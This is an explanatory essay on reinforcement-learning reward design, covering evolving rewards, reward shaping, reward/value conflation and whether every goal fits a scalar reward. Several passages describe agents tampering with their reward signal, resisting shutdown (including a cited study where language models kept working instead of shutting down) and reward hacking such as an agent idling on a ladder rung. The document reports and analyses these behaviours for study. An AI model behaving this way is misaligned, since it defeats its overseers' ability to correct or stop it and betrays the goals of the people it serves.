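All of these rewards stay fixed once written. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* tests Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE), a method that lets a population of agents change its rewards over time. The agents live for up to 200 seconds in a simulated world with plants to eat. They share one policy, which keeps learning throughout, but each agent has its own weights for how rewarding it finds food, offspring, coins and a few other things.

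Whenever an agent becomes a mother, RULE compares what the agent has earned from each source with the expectation it inherited for that age. If the agent has earned more than expected, its child inherits a higher weight for that source and a higher expectation. If it has earned less, the child inherits lower values for both.

On its own, this rule would strengthen whatever the agents already do. For example, a mother that has picked up an unusual number of coins has children that like coins more. Births and deaths correct this, because agents that chase coins spend less time eating and mating, so they leave fewer children to inherit the habit.

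In the main experiment, coins were useless to the agents but started out as rewarding as food, with both weights at 0.3. The number of coins in the world then kept increasing. All 80 populations with fixed rewards died out, whether or not they went on learning, while 18 of the 22 populations with RULE survived. In other runs, picking up a coin also gave or took away energy and made reproduction more or less likely.

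| Effect of picking up a coin | Final weight for coins | Final weight for food | Populations that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.32 | 18 of 22 |
| Weak benefit | 1.0 | 0.04 | 6 of 6 |
| Strong benefit | 1.0 | 0.13 | 6 of 6 |
| Weak harm | 0.01 | 0.24 | 9 of 12 |
| Strong harm | – | – | 0 of 12 |

The populations gave up useless and mildly harmful coins, but came to favour nourishing coins so strongly that they lost most of their interest in food. In the runs where coins were very harmful, the number of coins also rose faster, and the agents died before their rewards could change enough. Agents that had never seen a coin and started with a weight close to zero learned to collect nourishing coins and ignored useless ones.

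In the populations with fixed rewards, every agent already received a penalty of 1 for dying before the end of its natural lifespan, more than three times the reward for a coin. The agents would have earned more by collecting fewer coins and living longer, but they died out before they learned to do so.

RULE did better, but only by letting agents that valued coins die without reproducing, and few engineers could afford to lose robots at that rate. It also changes only the weights of items on a list that a person wrote.

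### An agent that can set its own reward

An agent in the real world may also be able to interfere with its reward signal. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), analyse this possibility using idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Each agent has a "delusion box" that can rewrite all of its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent receives its reward as part of its observations, so it can program the box to show the maximum reward, 1, at every step.

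The agent does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Trying the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most r̄ if the box exists and 1 if it does not, so at most P·r̄ + (1 − P) overall. Trying the box is therefore better once P is greater than 1/(2 − r̄). An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will use the box if it is more than two-thirds sure the box exists. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out that Ring and Orseau's arguments on this point look formal but are not complete proofs.

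An agent guaranteed a reward of 1 at every step can gain nothing more from the world, but it can still lose that reward. Ring and Orseau next let the environment alter the agent's own code, and they compare the reward-seeker with a "survival agent", which gets 1 whenever its code is unchanged and 0 otherwise. In the case they analyse, any alteration turns the agent into one that always takes the same action and sets the box to show a reward of 0. A reward-seeker using the box therefore gets 1 while its code is intact and 0 afterwards. The survival agent gets the same rewards, so the best policy is the same for both.

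The equivalence depends on the agent still being able to see the world while the box feeds it false rewards, since otherwise it could not watch for threats. Ring and Orseau argue, but do not prove, that it holds more widely "under reasonable circumstances". If they are right, rewarding a very capable agent for useful work could produce the same behaviour as rewarding it for surviving, provided the agent can alter its own reward signal.

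The survival agent is also timid. Suppose the environment deletes the agent's code for one step each time the agent tries a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this pattern, it will never try that action again, so it will not find out if the danger later goes away.

### What a survival reward leaves out

Suppose the owner of the fruit-picking robot gives it a reward of 1 for every step it is running and nothing for fruit. Staying in either field is then worth 10, and so is walking back and forth between them, so every policy is optimal and the robot has nothing to learn. If its battery runs down and the only charger is in the near field, the robot has to learn to visit the charger, but what it does the rest of the time doesn't affect its reward. Rewarding survival rules out behaviours that end in death but does not choose among the others, of which there are usually a great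 many, including ways of living as different as a fox's and a tapeworm's.

Rosseau and colleagues see this openness as an advantage because they want to see which strategies emerge. They predict that genes will spread, but they don't predict any particular strategy. Someone who wants a learner to do a particular task, such as picking fruit, needs to specify a more precise reward.

The owner could get the robot to pick fruit by making its survival depend on the work, supplying electricity only in exchange for fruit. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* suggests something similar for simulated businesses, with money in place of energy and bankruptcy in place of death. But the robot's owner still has to decide how much electricity to give for each kilogram and whether bruised fruit counts. These decisions amount to a reward function with electricity as the reward, and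 it can go wrong like any other, for instance if the robot learns to put stones on the scales.

### The off switch

A robot that is rewarded for running also has a reason to resist being switched off. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step, with a discount factor of 0.9, and there is a 10% chance after each step that its owner switches it off for good. Its expected return is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9), or about 5.3. Disabling the switch would raise this to 10, a gain of almost five steps' reward. Making all the rewards negative would not help, because the robot would then try to get itself switched off.

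But a robot with no reward for survival can have the same incentive. If the owner gives it a reward of 2 for each step of picking in the far field, the same risk of being switched off lowers its return from 20 to about 10.5, because a robot that is off picks no fruit. It would learn to charge its battery for the same reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that some instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. If so, leaving survival out of the reward function does not stop an agent from trying to survive.

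In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) examines a more formal version by Elliott Thornley. Thornley considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, press it, or make it less likely that anyone else will press it. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, it will try to keep others from pressing it, and if it prefers what it expects to happen after a press, it will press the button itself. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent cares only about outcomes and not about whether it has tampered with the button.

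Thorstad accepts that self-preservation helps with many goals, but denies that this alone makes agents likely to resist shutdown. One of an agent's goals could be to respect what people want. Self-preservation might serve its other goals but conflict with that one, so its behaviour depends on how much weight each goal has. An agent's preferences can also depend on what people ask of it. Thorstad's dog likes to eat disgusting things it finds on walks, but drops them when told to.

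This is a good reply for agents that have other goals, but it doesn't help with an agent rewarded only for surviving, which has no other goal that could outweigh staying on. A robot rewarded for gathering fruit could also be rewarded for stopping when asked, and with the right weights on the two rewards it would stop. Rewarding a robot for staying on also gives it a task it can never finish, whereas a robot rewarded for filling a hundred crates has little use for its battery after the last one.

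In recent tests, language models told to shut down have mostly complied. But *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) found that none of seven models complied in every case, and some that carried on gave unfinished work as their reason.

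## Why not reward the final goal and nothing else?

The owner of the fruit-picking robot wants fruit, so the obvious plan is to reward the robot for fruit and nothing else. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto recommend this in the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They write that rewards should specify what a robot should achieve, not how (quoted in Singh and colleagues). Their reason, which Marklund and colleagues quote, is that an agent rewarded for subgoals might find a way to reach them without reaching the real goal.

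Barto later worked with Singh and Lewis on experiments in which following this advice made agents perform worse. An agent that learns slowly, or that cannot see or plan far enough, often does better at the final goal when it also receives rewards for something else.

### The optimal reward problem

Singh and colleagues start from four ingredients: a learning agent, a set of reward functions it could use, a distribution of environments it might live in, and a fitness function F that scores its whole life. To test a reward function r, they draw an environment at random, let the agent learn from r for a lifetime, and record its history h. The optimal reward is the one with the highest expected fitness,

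r* = argmax E[F(h)],

where the expectation covers both the choice of environment and chance events during the agent's life.

The definition in *MLREF* scores only the finished policy. Here the score covers the learner's whole life, so mistakes made while learning count too. A reward that eventually produces a perfect policy can score lower than one that quickly produces a fairly good policy.

The candidates include "fitness-based" rewards, which give one value to events that raise fitness and another to everything else. The optimal reward cannot do worse than these, because they are among the candidates, but Singh and colleagues wanted to know whether it does better.

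### Hungry and thirsty

Their first experiment takes place on a 6-by-6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. In each environment, one corner always has food and another always has water, but the locations change between environments. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for a single step, and each step without hunger adds 1 to its fitness. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat. After a drink, the agent has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

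The agents used Q-learning with γ = 0.99 and lived for 75,000 steps. Their reward could depend only on whether they were hungry and whether they were thirsty, so each reward function consisted of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 combinations, and for each one they used the learning and exploration rates that suited it best. This combination won:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
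|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the top row matters most. The two numbers in that row differ by 0.04, which is a penalty for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one included such a penalty, even though water has no fitness value of its own.

Fitness peaked with a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range of penalties did better than no penalty. Under some reward functions, agents were free of thirst much more of the time but ate too little, because not being thirsty was so rewarding.

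An agent rewarded only for eating has to drink, cross the grid, and eat before becoming thirsty again, all by accident. With the penalty, drinking improves its reward immediately, so it can learn to drink as a separate step, though it still has to learn where the water is. Singh and colleagues describe this as a division of labour between the reward function, which captures what all the environments have in common, and the learned value function, which captures the layout of one of them.

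The negative rewards also encourage exploration. The agent's initial estimates are all close to zero, so an action that has brought −0.05 soon looks worse than one it has never tried. A reward of zero for everything except eating doesn't have this effect. Singh and colleagues suggest that this is why the simplest fitness-based rewards, which had this form, did very poorly.

### Why play might be rewarding

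Their second experiment concerns behaviour like the kitten's, which Keramati and Gutkin's theory of bodily needs did not cover. Two boxes stand in corners of the same grid. A closed box contains food. When the agent opens it, the box is half-open for one step, and the agent has to eat during that step or the food escapes. Each meal adds 1 to fitness. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. This time Singh and colleagues searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

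In one version, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing an agent did in that time could raise its fitness. The best reward function still favoured opening boxes, giving a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half-open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were good at getting food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward only then began to learn that opening boxes led to food.

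The best reward also made agents walk back and forth between the boxes and eat from both. This was the better strategy in most environments because the walk took fewer than ten steps on average, while an open box took about ten steps to close. Agents with the fitness-based reward mostly waited beside one box.

Animals seem to find exploration rewarding in itself. Singh and colleagues (2010) describe experiments in which hungry rats chose to explore unfamiliar spaces instead of eating, and crossed electrified grids to reach those spaces. The appeal of exploring did not fade when no food followed, as it should have if the rats had only learned that exploring leads to food. The boxes experiment suggests why natural selection might have produced such a reward, but does not show that it did.

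### A reward to suit the learner's limits

In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) attribute these results to the agent's limitations. They distinguish the designer's reward, which measures what the designer wants, from the agent's reward, which the agent uses to learn or plan. They conjecture that an agent with no limitations would do best with the designer's reward, and that the two rewards should differ only to compensate for the agent's limitations.

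One experiment simulates a bird that looks for worms in three dead-end corridors. Whenever it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. The designer's reward is 1 per worm. The bird can see the worm and plans a fixed number of steps ahead, but from some positions it must plan eight steps ahead to reach any reward. A bird that plans fewer steps finds every action equally good from those positions and moves at random.

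Sorg and colleagues added a reward of 1 − 1/c for each action, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action in the same place. Repeating an action after one step earns nothing, while repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9. They tuned the weights of the two rewards separately for each planning depth. The added reward made no difference to a bird that could not plan, or to one that could plan eight or more steps ahead. It helped birds with planning depths in between, in some cases as much as two extra steps of planning would have.

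The effect was larger in the next experiment, which removed a different ability. The bird could plan any distance ahead, but it could see the worm only when standing on it and had no memory of where it had just looked.

| Agent | Worms eaten per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Designer's reward only | 0.09 |
| Random movement | 60 |
| Designer's reward plus reward for neglected actions | 745 |
| Agent that remembers where it has looked | 1,153 |

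The bird rewarded only for eating did far worse than one moving at random. Its model of the world predicted worms in places where it had eaten before, so it got stuck. The best combined reward had a weight of 0.989 on neglected actions and only 0.147 on eating, although eating was the designer's only goal. Giving the bird a memory worked better still, so a special reward is the best remedy only when the designer can't remove the learner's limitation.

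In another grid, the bird could not tell apart two neighbouring squares in a dark room. With the designer's reward, it kept entering and leaving on the same side because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. When it was penalised for visiting places where its predictions had been poor, it took the long way round and ate more than six times as many worms as with the designer's reward. The same weights worked well in a grid where the obstacle was a strong fan. These grids are tiny and were built to expose particular weaknesses, but Sorg and colleagues also got an improvement on Acrobot, a standard exercise in which a learner swings a jointed arm upwards. Adding a reward for the height of the arm's tip helped at every setting of the learner except the coarsest.

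The economists Samuelson and Swinkels had reached a similar conclusion about people in 2006. They argued, as Singh and colleagues report, that someone who fully understood how the world works would leave the most descendants by aiming to do so, but that it helps everyone else to value things like food and sex for their own sake.

A reward that suits one learner can be bad for another. With a discount factor of 0.4, the fruit robot never leaves the near field, although the far field yields twice as much. If its owner adds a bonus of 5 each time the robot walks from the near field to the far one, leaving is worth 6.33 and staying 1.67, so the robot goes to the far field. It stays there because walking back to earn another bonus isn't worth the delay. A more far-sighted robot, with a discount factor of 0.9, would have gone to the far field without the bonus. Once there, staying is worth 20,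 but walking back and forth for the bonus is worth 23.7, so the robot does that and picks no fruit.

### Dota 2 and Gran Turismo

Designers faced the same choice in two well-known game-playing projects. OpenAI's 2019 paper describes one of them, OpenAI Five, which played the team strategy game Dota 2. Its reward was a weighted sum of signals from the game. People who knew Dota well chose the signals and weights at the start, and the team changed them only a handful of times. In a comparison that Mathewson quotes from the paper, an agent rewarded only for winning and penalised for losing learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway.

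Rewarding only the final goal worked in Dota, but it took a lot of training. AlphaGo's reward also depended only on wins and losses, but the program had first learned to imitate expert human games, and it searched ahead through possible moves. This search fits Sorg and colleagues' account, in which planning ahead reduces the need for intermediate rewards. But the human games helped too, and Go and Dota differ in too many ways for the comparison to test that account.

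*Gym-μRTS* (2021), a simplified strategy game for research, uses a reward similar to OpenAI Five's. An agent gets 10 for winning, 4 for each combat unit it produces, and 1 for each valid attack, among other rewards, so producing three combat units earns more than winning. The paper acknowledges that agents can collect more reward through other useful behaviour than by winning, and notes that the same was true of OpenAI Five. It avoids a much larger reward for winning because, anecdotally, large rewards can make these algorithms learn worse. It scores wins and losses separately to report how well the agents played.

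*Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes Sony's racing agent, which started from a reward for progress around the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025) recounts that an earlier agent had already achieved superhuman times with only one car on the track. In that setting, making progress quickly is almost the same as the goal. That was no longer true against opponents, so the team had to add its reward for overtaking. Mathewson also lists penalties for leaving the track, hitting a wall and losing traction. The team reported that these intermediate rewards gave the agent feedback for staying on the track and driving fast long before it could win a race.

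### Extra rewards that cancel out

Adding rewards for intermediate steps is called reward shaping. The fruit robot's bonus went wrong because the robot could collect it, walk back without penalty, and collect it again. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which shaping rewards avoid this problem.

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might measure how close the state is to the goal. Whenever the agent goes from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

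F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Reaching a state with a higher potential usually brings a bonus, and going back incurs a charge. Along a path through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, as does every later term, so everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The agent cannot change where it started, so the extra rewards shift the return of every policy by the same amount. This proves Ng and colleagues' theorem that a policy is optimal with the extra rewards exactly when it is optimal without them. Nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal, as Klassen (2016) points out in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

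For the fruit robot with γ = 0.9, suppose the potentials are the true values of the two fields, 18 and 20.

| State | Action | Original reward | Extra reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near field | Stay | 1 | 0.9 × 18 − 18 = −1.8 | −0.8 |
| Near field | Move | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 18 = 0 | 0 |
| Far field | Stay | 2 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 | 0 |
| Far field | Move | 0 | 0.9 × 18 − 20 = −3.8 | −3.8 |

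The best action in each field now earns 0 and the other earns less. With these rewards, the robot needs one round of Q-learning to find out that it should leave the near field, instead of the three it needed with the original rewards.

A designer who knew the true values would not need to train the robot, so in practice the potential is an estimate. Ng and colleagues tested this on a grid where each attempted move had an 80% chance of succeeding. They based the potential on the number of steps remaining, which they estimated by dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8. Potentials can also reward subgoals without changing which behaviour is optimal. In another grid, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

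Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization Are Equivalent*, proved that these rewards have the same effect on learning as using the potentials as the learner's initial Q-estimates, a first guess that experience then corrects. A bad guess can slow learning, according to a University of Queensland textbook, but the damage is limited because the optimal policy stays the same (Brown University lecture notes, 2024). For the same reason, anyone trying to infer the robot's rewards cannot tell from its final behaviour whether it received the extra ones.

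Keramati and Gutkin's reward for relieving a bodily need is also a difference between two states, but it has no factor γ, so some terms remained in their sum.

### What the theorem does not protect

The theorem does not cover a bonus that has no matching penalty. Klassen gives the example of a bicycle that loses 1 for each step and gets 100 at its destination. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step in the right direction, a step forward followed by a step back earns 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, the bicycle can repeat this forever and earn more than by arriving. With potentials, the step back loses an extra 3, so the pair of steps loses 2, as it did without the bonus.

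In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles near its starting point. Similarly, a racing game that gives a bonus for overtaking needs a penalty for losing a place, or the agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by letting the same rival past and overtaking it again.

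Differences of potential are the only shaping rewards that are safe in every environment. According to the Brown University notes, an agent can exploit any other kind in some environment. Such a reward may still be safe in a particular designer's environment. The thirst penalty, for instance, worked even though it is not a difference of potentials.

Even a proper potential can change which behaviour is best when training ends after a fixed time, because the potential of the last state is never subtracted. Suppose the fruit robot's shift lasts one step and the potentials are 0 for the near field and 5 for the far one. Staying earns 1 and moving earns 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the robot moves to the far field, even though the shift ends before it can pick anything there. Setting the potential to zero at the end of the shift fixes this.

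A potential also cannot help when the agent's optimal policy is poor for the designer. At a discount factor of 0.4, staying in the near field is optimal for the fruit robot, and by the theorem it stays optimal whatever potentials the owner chooses. Singh and colleagues make the same point about the bird that can't see the worm. The bird needs to keep exploring all its life, and an extra reward that leaves its optimal policy unchanged would not make it do so. They add that the effect of shaping fades as the agent learns, so a shaping reward for opening boxes might well have worn off before the food arrived.

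### A means that replaces the end

The thirst penalty worked because the experimenters found the right size by trying thousands of candidates. Marklund and colleagues show how badly a small reward for a means to the goal can turn out when nobody checks the result. Their environment has three states, and the agent can move or stay.

| State | True reward | Proxy reward | Result of moving |
|---|---|---|---|
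| Common | 0 | 0 | 1-in-50 chance of reaching the instrumental state |
| Instrumental | −1 | 1 | Terminal state |
| Terminal | 20 | 20 | Common state |

The agent can stay in the common or the instrumental state for any number of steps, but it always leaves the terminal state after one. Marklund and colleagues measure success by the average reward per step. In this example, the reward at the terminal state is M = 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is ε = 0.02, but their theorems cover other values too.

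If the agent always moves, a round trip takes 52 steps on average, with 50 in the common state and one in each of the others. The agent earns 20 − 1 = 19 per trip, or about 0.37 per step, which is the best possible average.

The proxy reward is correct except at the instrumental state, where it gives 1 instead of −1. The designer might have meant this as encouragement, since the agent has to pass through that state. Under the proxy, a round trip earns 21 in 52 steps, or about 0.40 per step, whereas staying in the instrumental state earns 1 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the instrumental state and never leaves. Its true average is −1, the worst any policy can achieve, whereas an agent that did nothing would have scored 0.

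Any proxy reward above about 0.39 at the instrumental state has this effect. The terminal state gives 20, but the agent can be there for at most one step in 52, while it can spend every step in the instrumental state. If the chance of leaving the common state were one in five, a round trip would take 7 steps and earn 3 per step under the proxy, and the same error would be harmless.

### How much confusion is too much

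A state's value here is the extra total reward an agent can expect from starting there instead of in the common state, if it acts optimally. The values are 0 for the common state, 18.3 for the instrumental state and 19.6 for the terminal state. The instrumental state has a high value despite its negative reward because the next step brings a reward of 20.

Marklund and colleagues say that a proxy conflates reward and value if, after rescaling or adding a constant, it equals

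(1 − β)r + βV,

where r is the true reward, V the value, and β a number above 0 and at most 1. A larger β means more confusion between means and ends. The proxy in the table has a β of about 0.10. With these numbers, anything above about 0.07 is enough to keep the agent in the instrumental state.

Marklund and colleagues prove that no amount of conflation is safe for every M and ε. However small the minimum β is, if M is large enough and ε small enough, every policy that is optimal for the proxy has a true average of −1. Their proof gives one pair of sufficient conditions, ε < β/3 and M > 9/β². For β = 0.1, the second condition requires a terminal reward above 900. These conditions are much stricter than necessary, since a terminal reward of 20 was enough in the example.

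Conflation of reward and value can also arise when the reward is learned from people's choices. Suppose people compare two single steps from the same state and tend to choose the better one, counting both its immediate reward and the value of the state it leads to. A standard method of learning rewards from such choices assumes that people considered only the immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that, given unlimited comparisons linking all the states, this method returns the value function plus a constant instead of the reward function.

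In the three-state environment, an agent trained on this learned reward would get 18.3 for every step in the instrumental state and would stay there. At ε = 0.02, it would stay for any terminal reward above about 1.02. When people compare longer stretches of behaviour, the method recovers a mixture of reward and value instead. The proof assumes that people judge values perfectly, so better human judgement would not solve the problem.

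Something similar seems to have happened in an Atari game. In a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues, an agent learned to play *Montezuma's Revenge* from a reward function inferred from human feedback. To finish the level, it had to cross a ladder and fetch a key. The learned reward was high when the agent went up the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues base this interpretation partly on a video of the agent, so it is plausible but not certain.

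They also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Treatment often starts by asking patients to resist a compulsion for a minute or so, and then for longer. If the therapist's reward is based on comparisons between transcripts of professional sessions, it may get a reward for each short success. Cured patients stop coming, which ends the rewards, so the therapist could get the most reward by repeating the first exercise for ever.

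Self-preservation can arise in the same way. If a system is meant to shut itself down but earns reward for each step towards doing so, it may keep taking those steps without finishing, because shutting down would end the rewards. In Bostrom's argument, by contrast, staying on is useful because it helps the system reach some other goal.

Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem about slight conflation only for the three-state environment. They expect similar trouble wherever two conditions hold: the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often, and it can spend a lot of time in states with high value but poor reward. They leave a general theorem to future work. Rewarding the fruit robot with the fields' values did no harm because its world doesn't meet the first condition, since the robot can stay in the far field permanently.

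### When it helps to reward a means

The designer of the three-state environment could safely tell the agent that the instrumental state is useful by using the values as potentials. Entering that state from the common one would then bring a bonus of 18.3, but each further step spent there would bring no bonus and still carry a penalty of 1. Every step of the round trip would earn about 0.37 on average. Over a long run, the extra rewards add up to the potential of the last state minus that of the first. This total cannot keep growing, so it doesn't affect the long-run average.

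Scores for how good each state is can do serious harm if a learner is rewarded for being in a high-scoring state, but are harmless if it is rewarded for moving to a better one. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws this contrast for tasks in which a machine has to track a target. A direct reward depends on how good the present state is, while a potential-based reward depends on how much the state has improved.

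The improvement has to be measured accurately, though. In the table for the fruit robot, the totals equal what researchers call the advantage of each action, which is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. A reward equal to the advantage preserves the optimal policies. But according to Marklund and colleagues, Knox and colleagues found in 2024 that agents did poorly in a set of test environments when their learned reward only approximated the advantage.

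The thirst penalty does reward a state, but the agent could not collect much reward by staying in it. A hungry agent that stayed beside the water and kept drinking would still get −0.01 per step, while each meal brought at least 0.5, and there was always more food across the grid. If the reward for not being thirsty had been high enough to make the agent stay there, it would have eaten less and its fitness would have fallen. Singh and colleagues would then have rejected that reward function, because they chose between candidates by fitness, not by the reward agents collected. A designer who had measured the true reward in the three-state environment would likewise have rejected the proxy.

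This kind of selection requires a reliable measure of the final goal and many trial lifetimes. Both are easy to get on a 6-by-6 grid. But the designer of the AI therapist would have to follow real patients long enough to see whether they recovered, and repeat this for every candidate reward.

The choice also depends on how capable the learner is. Singh and colleagues looked for the best reward for agents that would probably never find an optimal policy, while Marklund and colleagues studied what happens when an agent finds the optimal policy for its proxy. A weak learner may benefit from a reward for a means without ever discovering that it can keep collecting that reward instead of pursuing the goal, as the short-sighted fruit robot benefits from its walking bonus. Its designer might conclude from the good results that the reward is sound, and then use it to train a better learner that does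 discover this. A designer who rewards an agent for being in a state therefore needs to test that reward again whenever the learner improves. Potential-based rewards are less fragile in this respect, because improving the learner does not change which policies are optimal as long as its discount factor stays the same.

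## Can every goal be written as a reward?

The examples so far assumed that a true reward function exists, even if the designer fails to write it down. Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that one always does, writing that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time (quoted in Taha, *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*). In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count this reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

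The reward hypothesis is about goals. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton made the stronger claim that perception, language, social intelligence and all the other abilities that make up intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In their example, an agent gets a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To keep collecting more, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, how to use tools, and how to persuade people to help.

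TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the claim "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says its supporters repeatedly assert it without specific evidence. Glukhov's *Reward is not enough* (2022) argues that maximising reward does not explain knowledge, language or imitation. The pebble story is a thought experiment, so it can't settle the matter. The reward hypothesis is easier to test, because a single goal that no reward function can express would refute it.

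### Several goals, one number

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object to combining all of an agent's objectives into one number. A self-driving car, for example, has to balance travel time, energy use and the risk of harming people, animals and property. Silver and colleagues had written that a single reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums cannot produce every sensible compromise.

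Suppose the fruit robot can take three routes. The fast route scores 10 for speed and 0 for care, the careful route scores 0 and 10, and the middle route scores 4 on both. The owner judges a route by its lower score, so the middle route is best. But for any weights on speed and care that add up to 1, the middle route has a weighted total of 4, and the better of the other two has at least 5.

This is a problem for weighted sums, but a reward can combine scores in other ways. The owner can set the robot's reward to the lower of the two scores, which is still one number. If the scores build up over a day, the state also has to include the running totals.

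Vamplew and colleagues also draw on biology, arguing that animals have many objectives whose relative importance keeps changing. Pain, for instance, needs an immediate response, while hunger can wait. Hamidi and Deacon, who also criticise scalar reward, think that having many drives does not rule it out. Keramati and Gutkin's formula turns hunger and thirst into one number, and a scalar reward can reflect their changing importance if the state includes the condition of the body.

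The practical arguments for keeping objectives separate are better. According to Vamplew and colleagues, an agent with separate objectives can adapt quickly when people change their priorities, and it can explain the trade-offs it made. These are good reasons to build agents with several rewards, but they don't show that a single reward could not express the same goal.

### A goal that no Markov reward expresses

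A cart carries crates along corridor A, returns along corridor B, and repeats this forever. In each corridor it can keep to the left or right. The owner doesn't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same in both corridors, so that people know where to walk.

A Markov reward depends only on the present state and action, here the corridor and the side. Let A_L be the reward for keeping left in corridor A, and define A_R, B_L and B_R similarly. With γ = 0.9 and a start in corridor A, visits to A have a total weight of 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 5.26, and visits to B have a total weight of 4.74.

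| Policy | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Left in both | Yes | 5.26 A_L + 4.74 B_L |
| Right in both | Yes | 5.26 A_R + 4.74 B_R |
| Left in A, right in B | No | 5.26 A_L + 4.74 B_R |
| Right in A, left in B | No | 5.26 A_R + 4.74 B_L |

The returns of the two acceptable policies add up to 5.26 (A_L + A_R) + 4.74 (B_L + B_R), and so do the returns of the two unacceptable policies. If both acceptable policies had higher returns than both unacceptable ones, their returns would add up to more, so no choice of the four rewards can rank the policies this way. The same is true for other discount factors, which change only the weights.

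The owner could settle for a reward of 1 for keeping left. Keeping left in both corridors would then return 10. The owner would be just as happy with keeping right in both, but that would return 0, less than either unacceptable policy.

Adding a little memory to the state solves this problem. Suppose the state includes the side the cart kept to on its last trip, and the cart gets a reward of 1 whenever it keeps to that side again. Both acceptable policies then get 0 on the first trip and 1 on every later trip, for a return of 9, while both unacceptable policies have a return of 0. The reward is still Markov because the previous action is now part of the state. But remembering one action doubles the number of states, and remembering the last 20 multiplies it by more than a million.

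### Finding a reward when one exists

The counterexample comes from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. In their version the agent has to choose different actions in the two states, but swapping the names of the actions in one state turns that task into the cart's. They consider three ways in which a designer might specify a task:

- a set of acceptable policies
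- a ranking of policies, which may leave some pairs unranked
- a ranking of trajectories, meaning sequences of states and actions of a fixed length

For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward.

The answer can depend on whether the acceptable policies must be equally good. Suppose the cart's owner objects only to keeping right in both corridors. A reward of 1 for keeping left gives the three acceptable policies returns of 10, 5.26 and 4.74, all above the fourth policy's return of 0. But no reward can make those three equal and the fourth worse, because the two pairs of policies in the table always have the same total return.

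Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or reports that none exists. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm first computes the discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state, which does not depend on the rewards. The policy's return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward, so each requirement that one policy must beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The algorithm then uses linear programming to look for rewards that satisfy all the inequalities by the widest margin.

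The algorithm compares the acceptable policies only with their neighbours, the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because any policy that is not optimal can be improved one state at a time. Improvements that start from an unacceptable policy must pass through a neighbour to reach the acceptable set, so a policy that is better than every neighbour is also better than every other unacceptable policy.

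Abel and colleagues ran the algorithm on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and such sets became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not much like the goals people have, so we can't infer from this how often a designer would run into the problem.

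Specifying a task as a set of acceptable policies is also odd, because a designer who can list them could install one and skip the training. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) make a similar objection in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* and instead start from preferences about what happens.

### Five conditions on preferences

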